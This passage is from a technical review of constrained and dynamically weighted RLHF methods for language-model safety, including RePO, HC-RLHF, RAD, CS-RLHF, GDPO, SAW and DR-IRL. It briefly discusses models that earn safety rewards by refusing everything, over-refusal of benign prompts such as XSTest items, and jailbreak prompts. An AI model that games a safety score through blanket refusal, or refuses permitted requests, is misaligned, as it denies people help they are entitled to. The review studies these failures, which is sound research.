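The last approach leaves the model unchanged. In LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), Chittepu and colleagues find λ from scored samples of the reference policy, much as in one-shot dualisation. Raising λ never raises the average cost, so a binary search is enough. For each user prompt, the model generates N complete responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called best-of-N.

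The calibration works for whole responses because the reward and cost models score whole responses and π_λ is defined over them. A sampler that draws complete responses from π_λ has an average cost of exactly τ. Chittepu and colleagues apply this result to best-of-N, which only approximates π_λ. In the three-response example with λ = 0.346, the average cost should be 0, but best-of-2 gives +0.22, which breaks the limit, and best-of-4 gives −0.27.

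Other methods guide the model token by token. To follow π_λ exactly, they would multiply each possible next token's original probability by the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over every way the model might finish the response. There are too many possible endings to compute this average, so these methods use a score for the text so far instead.

Suppose β = 1 and two tokens are equally likely. After token A, the final score is +2 or −2 with equal probability. After token B, it is always 0.5. The exact rule chooses A 70% of the time because high-scoring endings count heavily. A method that uses the expected final score compares 0 with 0.5 and chooses A only 38% of the time. These errors can add up over a response, so the calibrated λ no longer ensures that the average cost meets the limit.

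Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in λ when the calibration uses a limited number of prompts and samples, assuming bounded scores and a dual function curved enough to have a clear minimum. The bound is very loose. If scores lie between −3 and 3, β is 1 and the search covers λ from 0 to 2, the bound's sampling term falls below 1 only with more than 10³¹ responses per prompt. The real error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for any practical sample size.

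In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, the calibration gave λ = 0.6. Lower values exceeded the cost limit, and higher values met it but reduced helpfulness. The scoring models from Safe RLHF rated best-of-N more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, though Safe RLHF had the best balance of the two. The token-by-token methods were less helpful than the original model.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N barely changed with λ, even when λ was zero. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That may be right, but the evidence that calibration helps still comes from learned scores, without human ratings to confirm it. LARA also moves computation from training to use, because the model has to generate N responses to every question.

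## What does "safe on average" leave out?

An average cost doesn't show how harmful individual responses are. A policy can meet a limit on the average and still give many harmful responses, as long as its other responses score far enough below zero. Researchers have proposed several stronger constraints, but some still limit only an average.

Safe RLHF's limit on the average is an expected-cost constraint. A per-response constraint is stricter:

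c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can give.

Any policy that meets the per-response constraint also has an average cost of at most zero, but the reverse isn't true. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts, where the first response has a cost of −10 and the second has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets an average limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. They call this "safety compensation".

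The problem comes partly from the cost model's scale, on which a score of −10 means a 0.005% chance of harm and +5 means 99.3%. Averaging these probabilities gives about 50%, which correctly reflects one harmful response in two. Averaging the scores hides this, because lowering the score of an almost certainly safe response from −5 to −10 offsets more harm elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues also looked for safety compensation during training. They selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although the cost model classified nearly half of its responses as harmful. Safe RLHF made little progress on safety. At the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still harmful, compared with a few under the researchers' own method. One would expect this result, because Safe RLHF's multiplier falls whenever the average cost is below the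 limit.

### Why Safe RLHF relaxed the strict form

Dai and colleagues started with the per-response constraint, but reinforcement learning works with averages. PPO scores a batch of sampled responses and estimates how a small change to the policy would affect the mean score. It can't check responses it didn't sample.

In some control problems, an algorithm can move the policy back to the nearest acceptable one after each update. Peng and colleagues point out that for a language model this would mean searching an enormous space of possible texts, using a cost function that has no simple formula. A language model also gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so it can't strictly meet a per-response constraint if any possible response is harmful.

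### Penalising only the positive part

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, turns the strict constraint back into an average. Let c⁺ = max(c, 0), so that a harmful response keeps its cost and a safe one counts as zero. An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero. The per-response constraint is therefore equivalent to E[c⁺] = 0, and RePO maximises

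E[r(x, y) − λ · c⁺(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the example with two prompts, the average of c⁺ is 2.5, so the harmful response now counts.

The usual theory of multipliers doesn't apply, because no policy can have an average c⁺ below zero and so Slater's condition fails. RePO's λ is therefore a penalty weight that only grows, and in theory has to grow forever.

In the earlier three-response example, the penalty subtracts 3λ from the harmful answer's score and leaves the scores of the refusal and the careful answer unchanged. Reducing the harmful answer's probability to 1% requires a weight λ of about 1.76, and each further tenfold reduction requires raising λ by about 0.77. The table compares this penalty with three other constraints.

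| Constraint | Refusal | Careful | Harmful | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 24% | 45% | 31% | 1.07 |
| Average cost at most −1.5 | 54% | 45% | 1% | 0.47 |
| Penalty on c⁺ with λ = 1.76 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 0.74 |
| No harmful responses | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.73 |

A stricter average limit also reduces the harmful answer to 1%, but the policy then refuses twice as often. The refusal has a cost of −2 and the careful answer a cost of −1, so the ordinary penalty favours the refusal even though both are safe. RePO's penalty is the same for both, so the choice between them depends on the reward.

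Because RePO's cut-off is at zero, it doesn't penalise a response with a cost of −0.1, even though the cost model gives that response a 48% chance of being harmful. A developer who wants more certainty can subtract a negative threshold from the cost before taking the positive part. But a strict rule also excludes every harmless answer that the cost model wrongly flags, and a low cost on another response can't offset that error.

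### How RePO works in training

RePO scores each batch as Safe RLHF does and then splits it in two. For responses with a cost of zero or less, the policy update considers only the reward. For the others, it uses the combination from Safe RLHF, (A_r − λ · A_c) / (1 + λ). After adding the two parts and dividing by the batch size, RePO updates the weight:

λ ← min(λ + α · average of c⁺, λ_max).

Peng and colleagues kept λ between 1 and 15 for Alpaca-7B, with α = 0.1. If the average of c⁺ stayed at 2, λ would rise from 1 to 15 in 70 steps.

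They split the batch by cost because the sign of an advantage doesn't show whether a response is harmful. If the value model predicted a cost of +5 and a harmful response has a cost of +2, its cost advantage is −3. The split doesn't completely solve this problem, because the penalty on harmful responses still uses the advantage. With an advantage of −3, the penalty would make the harmful response more likely. Later in training, when the value model might predict −10, the same response would have an advantage of +12 and the penalty would strongly discourage it.

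Dividing by 1 + λ also weakens the link to the theory. For harmful responses, the cost's share of the weight reaches 94% at λ = 15 and can never exceed 100%. Increasing λ therefore mainly removes the reward for harmful responses, while the penalty levels off.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with released models that other teams had trained from Alpaca-7B using Safe RLHF and SACPO. The reward column shows the change from the starting model.

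| Model | Reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | n/a | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

The cost model gave Safe RLHF's responses an average cost far below zero, but it still classified more than 9% of them as harmful. RePO cut this share by more than half and also had the highest reward.

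RePO was trained with the same cost model that produced the first set of safety figures, so it had learned to score well on that model. GPT-4's lower figures come from different prompts, 418 from other safety datasets and 100 from Safe RLHF's test data, so the gap between the two sets doesn't measure the cost model's error. The order of the models is still informative, because SACPO, which trains without a cost model, ranked below Safe RLHF under the cost model and above it under GPT-4. RePO ranked first under both.

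Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the positive-part penalty, because they consider it the main difference between the methods. This is clearest in their second experiment, where they trained both methods themselves on Llama-3.2-3B. The cost model rated 91.46% of RePO's responses safe and GPT-4 rated 68.60% safe, compared with 76.74% and 45.91% for Safe RLHF. However, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high, and the researchers list a reduced reward scale only for RePO, so some of the improvement may come from those settings.

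### Testing the average before release

A developer can also be wrong about the average itself, since a batch or test set contains only a sample of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with HC-RLHF, which keeps the expected-cost constraint but releases a model only if there is strong statistical evidence that it meets the limit.

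HC-RLHF first splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. It trains a candidate policy on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where K depends on the desired confidence and on the number of samples. The candidate then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. A t-test, a standard method for estimating a mean from a sample, gives an upper bound on the true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

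Suppose the developer accepts a 10% risk of error and the costs have a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about 0.2 above the measured average, so a policy meets a limit of zero if its measured average is about −0.2 or less. With 100 prompts, the average must be about −1.3 or less.

Training uses a much larger margin, partly because repeated checks on the same data make a candidate look safer than it is. With the researchers' settings and an example batch of 64 responses, K is about 0.69, so the training target is an average cost of about −6.9. The margin grows with the spread of the costs, so it somewhat discourages extreme costs as well as a high average.

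In this example, the theorem guarantees at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. It does not limit the cost of any single response. If costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a policy with an average cost of −0.3 passes the test on 4,000 prompts even though 49% of its responses fall on the harmful side of zero.

The guarantee also covers only one use of the test. Suppose a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, testing each on fresh prompts. If every candidate's true average is just above the limit, the chance of a false pass within ten attempts is about 65%. The theorem counts "No Solution Found" as safe, although the earlier model may be less safe than the rejected candidate.

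Zero also has no fixed meaning on the cost scale. The researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that fix the scale in Safe RLHF, so adding an arbitrary constant to every score could turn a pass into a failure. Even a correct and precise statistical result therefore concerns a limit that nobody has tied to harm.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In another experiment, with one run at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 compared answers from 3-billion-parameter models trained with the two methods. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, and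 more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. HC-RLHF's larger training margin may explain much of the improvement in safety, so Safe RLHF with a lower threshold would have been a fairer comparison.

### Comparing whole distributions of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is a later paper involving two of the same researchers. Its method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), compares all the costs of the new policy with those of the reference policy, not just the averages.

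Suppose each policy gives 100 responses, and we sort each set from lowest to highest cost. If the new policy's cost is no higher than the other's at any position, its responses are at least as safe across the whole distribution. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. The cost at a given position is a quantile, written Q(q), where q is the share of responses at or below that cost.

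Full dominance is hard to enforce, so RAD requires a minimum amount of improvement:

∫ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))⁺ dq ≥ κ.

Taking the positive part counts only the quantiles that improve. A hypothetical example with four equally likely costs and κ = 10 shows the effect.

| Position | Reference policy | New policy | Improvement | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | −6 | −30 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | −2 | −20 | 18 | 18 |
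| Third | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most harmful | 6 | 12 | −6 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −9 | 9 | 10.5 |

The new policy meets the constraint although its worst response has twice the cost it had before. It would fail an ordinary limit requiring the average cost to fall by 10. With equal weight on every quantile, RAD's constraint is weaker than an average limit with the same κ. Any policy that meets the average limit also meets RAD's constraint, because ignoring the negative entries can only raise the total.

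Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't certify dominance. Their guarantee of lower risk holds if no quantile gets worse. The constraint doesn't require this, though they say it typically becomes nearly true by the end of training.

Unequal weights are more useful. For example, a developer can count only the most harmful 25% of responses, which corresponds to a risk measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The new policy in the table then fails because its only entry in that range got worse. Other weightings count every quantile but give more weight to the harmful end. RAD compares two policies, so adding the same number to all costs doesn't change the result, and the constraint itself works even if a cost of zero has no particular meaning.

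During training, RAD approximates the comparison with a smooth function and uses it to give each response a bonus. The bonus sums contributions from the quantiles at or above the response's cost, so low-cost responses earn more. A multiplier scales the bonus, as in Safe RLHF.

The researchers tested seven weightings on a 3-billion-parameter model. They set Safe RLHF's threshold to −10 to match κ = 10 and a starting average of about zero. The first figures below come from the cost model used in training. The other two show how often GPT-4o-mini judged each method's response the less harmful one on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used to train either method. The remaining comparisons were ties.

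| RAD weighting | Safe responses | RAD less harmful | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Most harmful only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising with cost (power) | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

Safe RLHF's responses were safe 93% of the time, so equal weighting brought no improvement, as the algebra would suggest. The CVaR version produced safe responses more often, even though its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. This is good evidence that the average can rank two policies in the wrong order. The tradeoff was a lower reward than Safe RLHF's in most comparisons. The HarmBench results are less certain because, for several weightings, the methods differed by less than the variation across three training runs, though the power weighting had a clearer lead.

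### What does "certifiable" mean?

Pandit and colleagues make the strongest claim in the name of their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF). They train a cost model on binary safety labels, as described earlier, and replace the changing multiplier with a fixed weight λ:

maximise J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0).

Here J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost minus the threshold. Like RePO, the method penalises only positive values, but it averages the costs before checking whether the result is positive. In the example with costs of −10 and +5, J_C is −2.5 at a threshold of zero, so the penalty is zero. RePO replaces the negative cost with zero before averaging, which gives an average of 2.5.

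In the three-response example, whenever λ is above 0.346, the CS-RLHF formula leads to the best policy among those with an average cost of zero. That policy gives the harmful answer 31% of the time, and raising λ to 1.76 or even 100 doesn't change that. The formula's advantage over an ordinary fixed penalty is that the developer needs only a high enough weight instead of exactly the right one.

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Pandit and colleagues write that the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a limit on every response would make training too sensitive to the worst violation. Yet they criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average. They call guarantees for individual cases essential against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

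Their cost model reduces the problem of safety compensation because it outputs a probability, so no response can score −10. The average is the predicted share of harmful responses, and a limit of 0.05 means that this share can be at most 5%. A limit of 0.5, the cut-off the researchers use to classify single responses, would allow half of the responses to be certainly harmful.

The main theorem states that the best policy for the formula exceeds the cost limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the rewards. Its proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward, but the theorem also allows negative rewards, for which λ has to be twice as large. For rewards between −5 and 5 and an allowed violation of 0.05, λ has to be at least 200.

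Pandit and colleagues choose λ by experiment, as with an ordinary fixed weight, rather than calculating it from the theorem. At λ = 30, every response in one test scored as safe, but helpfulness dropped considerably. In theory, the penalty disappears as soon as the average meets the limit, so a large weight shouldn't have this effect. Large updates may have carried the policy far past the limit before the penalty switched off.

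The method still did well in practice. The comparison of cost models described earlier was part of a larger experiment that also varied the penalty. People judged responses to prompts from the researchers' own dataset.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
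| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points and the new cost model alone raised it by 11.3, while the two together raised it by 29.6. The study doesn't explain why the combined gain is so much larger than the sum of the two separate gains. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment on different prompts.

A best-of-10 version of CS-RLHF penalizes each response individually. It returns the candidate with the highest r − λ · max(c − d, 0), where d is the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee applies to a single response, but only to its score. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the same procedure used Safe RLHF's models.

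### Scores and actual harm

All four methods rely on a cost model, so their theorems would hold even if the model's scores had nothing to do with harm. CS-RLHF reports that its cost model classified 898 of the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts as safe, but human reviewers found 56 of those, or about 6%, unsafe, and no value of λ can correct such errors.

The prompts can also change after release. HC-RLHF's theorem assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the safety test, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that people may rephrase requests to avoid detection. CS-RLHF's theorem doesn't cover a shift towards jailbreaks either. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF still gave 14 unsafe responses according to its own cost model, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF.

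HC-RLHF's final test could support a claim about harm if people, rather than a cost model, judged the held-out responses. If they found 20 harmful responses among 1,000, the developer could say with 90% confidence that the true rate was below about 2.6%. That figure would apply only to similar prompts, and it would depend on the reviewers' judgement rather than on the cost model the policy was trained against.

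## How do dynamic reward schemes change the weights of several objectives?

Dynamic reward schemes differ mainly in the signal they use to adjust their weights. For the Lagrange multiplier, the signal is the gap between the measured cost and its limit. Other schemes respond to how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, how much each objective can still improve, how widely each reward's scores vary, or how difficult a prompt is. Most of these other schemes don't enforce a limit. Researchers designed them to speed up training or balance several goals, and tested them mostly on mathematics, summaries and tool use, in which a model calls outside software.

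### Distance from a target

An early case concerns the KL penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let β vary:

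e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

In one experiment, the target KL divergence was 8. A divergence of 8.8 is 10% too high, so β, the weight on the KL penalty, rises by 1%. At 10 or more, β rises by 2%, the most the clipping allows, and would double in 35 updates at that rate. When the divergence is below the target, β falls, which lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward.

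This makes β a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on KL divergence. In control engineering terms, the rule is integral control of ln β because β accumulates past errors, although Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller. β can overshoot for the same reason as λ, but the clipping prevents sudden jumps.

OpenAI also used fixed coefficients in later work. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing β by hand, usually 0.02, to keep the KL divergence in a range the researchers thought reasonable. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports the best results with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ones at 0 and 2. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that the best β changed with the reward model, so these values don't transfer automatically. A KL target reduces this searching, but someone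 still has to choose the target. KL divergence also doesn't measure harm, because a policy can move the same distance from the reference model by refusing more often or by giving more dangerous answers.

### Learning progress

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust training according to progress on several objectives. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each answer received three separate rewards of 0 or 1, for being correct, short and clearly explained.

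Their first method looks at the best trade-offs reached so far. A checkpoint belongs to this set, called the Pareto front, if no other checkpoint is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Suppose there are two objectives and two such checkpoints, with scores of (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7). Together they cover an area of 0.52, counting every point that at least one of them matches or beats. A new checkpoint at (0.7, 0.7) raises the area to 0.54. With more objectives the area becomes a volume, and the gain in volume, ΔHV, sets a factor that multiplies the whole reward:

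0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV).

In the example, the factor is 0.53, compared with 0.5 for a checkpoint that adds nothing. The factor changes the size of the updates, much as a different learning rate would. It leaves the developer's chosen weights unchanged, so this is not dynamic weighting in the sense used here.

With standard GRPO, the factor should have no effect, because a factor common to all rewards cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Yet Lu and colleagues report 85.0% accuracy with the method and 83.2% without it for one set of weights under GRPO. If their version of GRPO includes this division, the result implies that differences of this size can arise by chance.

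The second method does change the ratio. For each objective i it computes a gradient g_i, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would improve that objective fastest. It then updates the weights with

I_i = g_i · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

w_i ← w_i · exp(η · I_i / μ),

and rescales them to add up to one. K is the number of objectives, η is a step size and μ makes the weights change more slowly. The dot product I_i has two parts. One is the squared length of the objective's own gradient, which is large when there is still much to gain. The other measures how well the gradient agrees with those of the other objectives. An objective therefore gains weight if it can still improve a lot and if improving it also helps the rest.

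Lu and colleagues derived this rule by looking for the weights that would most improve the unweighted sum of all objectives after the next update. The developer no longer has to choose weights, but the method assumes that a point is worth the same on every objective.

They compared the learned weights with three fixed settings. The figures below are for GRPO and average the checkpoints on each run's Pareto front.

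| Weights (accuracy, brevity, clarity) | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 50%, 25%, 25% | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed: equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed: 25%, 37.5%, 37.5% | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Learned | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The learned weights matched the accuracy of the best fixed setting and made answers about a fifth shorter. The model quickly learned to write short answers, so the weight on brevity fell during training from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, the learned weights reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the best fixed weights. With a third algorithm, RLOO, two of the fixed settings were at least as accurate as the learned weights.

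However, fixed weights did just as well in the experiments on the first method, where the third setting reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. Those runs used a constant learning rate, while the runs in the table used a decreasing one and almost no clipping. The training settings apparently mattered about as much as learning the weights.

Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on SafeSQL, where a model writes code for database queries that must return the right results and resist attacks hidden in user input. They report better trade-offs than with fixed weights, especially for the gradient method. But a query can be both secure and correct, whereas a model cannot both refuse to help with a crime and give detailed instructions for it. The methods brought only limited gains on two other 8-billion-parameter models, where shortening the answers made them less accurate.

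### Spread of the scores

Unequal learning speeds also cause problems when the weights are fixed. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. Nearly all of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were short enough within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. For a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long, but reducing it to 0.25 clearly did.

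GDPO normalises each reward within its group before adding the rewards together, as Constrained GRPO does with reward and cost. It then normalises the totals over the whole batch. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response fails both tests. Ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other response passes one test or both. GDPO makes the gap between the responses' advantages twice as large when the other response passes both.

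GDPO keeps its weights fixed but divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so a raw point of reward counts for more as the scores become more alike. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

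In the last row, a short answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. This removed the incentive to give short wrong answers, and accuracy rose above that of the original model, but more answers were too long. A developer who would accept 5% of answers being too long can't set that rate directly and would have to keep adjusting the weights to reach it.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, argue that GDPO gives too much influence to rewards the model has already learned. When nearly all scores are alike, the remaining differences may be noise, and normalising inflates them. SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting) measures the spread of each reward with the coefficient of variation,

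CV = standard deviation / mean,

calculated over the whole batch. Each reward's weight is its share of the total CV. If the method works on advantages that GDPO has normalised, it also multiplies the weights by the number of rewards, which keeps their average at one.

Suppose a batch consists of four responses, each with a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1. The last two columns show the advantages before GDPO's final rescaling.

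| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.94 | +1.73 | 0 | +3.12 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.98 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.04 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.98 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.04 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.98 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.04 |

Response A is twice as helpful as the others and slightly less safe. After separate normalisation, its scores are +1.73 for helpfulness and −1.73 for safety, so GDPO gives it an advantage of zero and this group contributes nothing to training. The coefficient of variation is 0.35 for helpfulness and 0.018 for safety. SAW therefore gives helpfulness 95% of the weight, and training strongly favours A.

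If the 0.04 difference in safety is noise, SAW is right to discount it. But if the scores are probabilities of being safe, A is three times as likely to be harmful, and SAW has almost eliminated that difference from the comparison. The spread of the scores doesn't show which is true.

He and colleagues tested SAW on tool use with two rewards, one for correct calls and one for the right format. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and SAW then shifted weight to format, which the model learned sooner than with ordinary GRPO. The effect on accuracy was small:

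| Model and method | Equal weights | Gradient method | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

Each figure averages four evaluations, so the figures don't show how much results would vary between training runs. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO, but the same language model judged the summaries in training and testing.

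SAW's clearest advantage is that it adds little training time. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a GRPO step took 119 seconds on its own, 122 with SAW and 344 with the gradient method. Lu and colleagues found that the gradient method reached its best checkpoints about six steps earlier on average, out of roughly 70. That doesn't make up for each step taking almost three times as long, although the researchers limited the extra computation by using gradients from only the middle layers of the model.

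### Difficulty of the example

DR-IRL adjusts the weight of each prompt. Cheng, Ma and colleagues developed it because safety datasets contain many examples of common harms and few of rare ones. They described it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) and published the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

The researchers collected 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. A language model wrote a refusal for every request, with brief reasons. The researchers then trained one reward model per category by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Each reward model learned to score the written refusal above the current response of the model being aligned, so nobody has to compare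 pairs of responses.

GRPO then uses these reward models, but multiplies all the advantages for a prompt by a coefficient α. One part of α is σ(d) / σ(d̄), where d is the difference in meaning between the model's response and the written refusal, measured by a text encoder, and d̄ is the average difference for the category. The other part is the same for every prompt in a category. It compares the average reward gap between the refusals and the model's responses, calculated with and without outliers, so it should usually be close to one.

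Cheng and colleagues say in one passage that a large coefficient marks an easy prompt, and in another that it marks a hard one. The formula gives a prompt more weight when the model's response is far from the refusal. The effect is mild, because if d lies between 0 and 1, then σ(d) lies between 0.50 and 0.73, and no prompt can count more than 1.46 times as much as another in its category.

The results below include resistance to jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1 (StrongReject), refusals of toxic prompts from real conversations (WildChat), and accuracy on school math problems (GSM8K).

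| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat refusals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.405 | 47.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.811 | 55.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama, seven reward models | 0.892 | 67.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama, DR-IRL | 0.936 | 74.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, before training | 0.381 | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.516 | 56.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen, seven reward models | 0.596 | 72.0% | 87.1% |
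| Qwen, DR-IRL | 0.880 | 81.5% | 89.7% |

The full method had the best scores in the table, and performance in mathematics didn't decline. The GRPO runs used a different dataset, so comparing the last two rows for each model is the best test of the difficulty coefficient. The coefficient raised the StrongReject score by 0.04 for Llama and 0.28 for Qwen. The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with such a mild coefficient and needs independent confirmation.

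Training with seven reward models gave slightly better results than training with one, but took 120 GPU-hours instead of 100. With one reward model, Llama's StrongReject score was 0.918 and its WildChat refusal rate was 71.5%.

DR-IRL has no reward for helpfulness and trains only on harmful requests, so the KL penalty has to preserve the model's usefulness. The sample refusals suggest why mathematics scores may not show a loss of usefulness. In one, the model declines to explain how a thief could enter a house without a key, which a worried homeowner might also ask. In another, it responds to a claim that rural children are less intelligent than city children by citing a "language barrier". Cheng and colleagues also report that the trained Llama model refused 99% of XSTest prompts, but refusal is appropriate only for the harmful ones.

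### What happens to a safety objective

A safety engineer needs to know how these schemes behave when harm becomes rare. Suppose a safety reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and the CV of the helpfulness reward stays at 0.35. If a share h of responses is harmful, the CV of the safety reward is √(h / (1 − h)), and SAW sets these weights:

| Harmful responses | Weight on safety |
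|---|---|
| 50% | 74% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 8% |

Like a Lagrange multiplier, SAW lowers the weight on safety as the model becomes safer. But at a 1% rate of harm, a multiplier keeps rising if the limit is 0.1% and falls if the limit is 10%. SAW has no limit, so it gives safety 22% of the weight in both cases. The weight also depends on the numbers the developer chooses for the scores. If safe responses score 2 and harmful ones score 1, safety gets about 12% instead of 22%.

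Learned cost models create a worse problem because their scores can be negative, and the CV needs a positive mean. When the lowest possible score is unknown, He and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch, though they say this needs further study. Suppose a batch of 512 responses has safety scores with a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 5 and a minimum of −10. Subtracting the minimum raises the mean to 15 and gives a CV of 0.33, so safety gets about half the weight. If one response is so harmful that it scores −40, the mean after subtraction is about 45 and the CV falls to 0.12, so safety gets only about a quarter of the weight.

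Under the gradient method, safety can lose weight while the model is still unsafe. Suppose the gradients are (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety, so the two objectives partly conflict. Their sum is (2, 1), which gives I = 6 for helpfulness and I = −1 for safety. With η/μ = 0.1 and equal starting weights, safety falls from 50% to 33% in one update. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough, but the bound can be very large and doesn't guarantee safety a useful minimum weight.

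GDPO doesn't reduce the weight on safety, but if safety is easy to learn, the model may favor it too much over other objectives. A model can earn a full safety score by refusing everything, just as it quickly learned to keep its answers short at the expense of accuracy.

### Adding a limit

Separate normalisation is the easiest of these ideas to combine with a constraint. Constrained GRPO already combines the two, but Girgis and colleagues didn't test it on harmful text.

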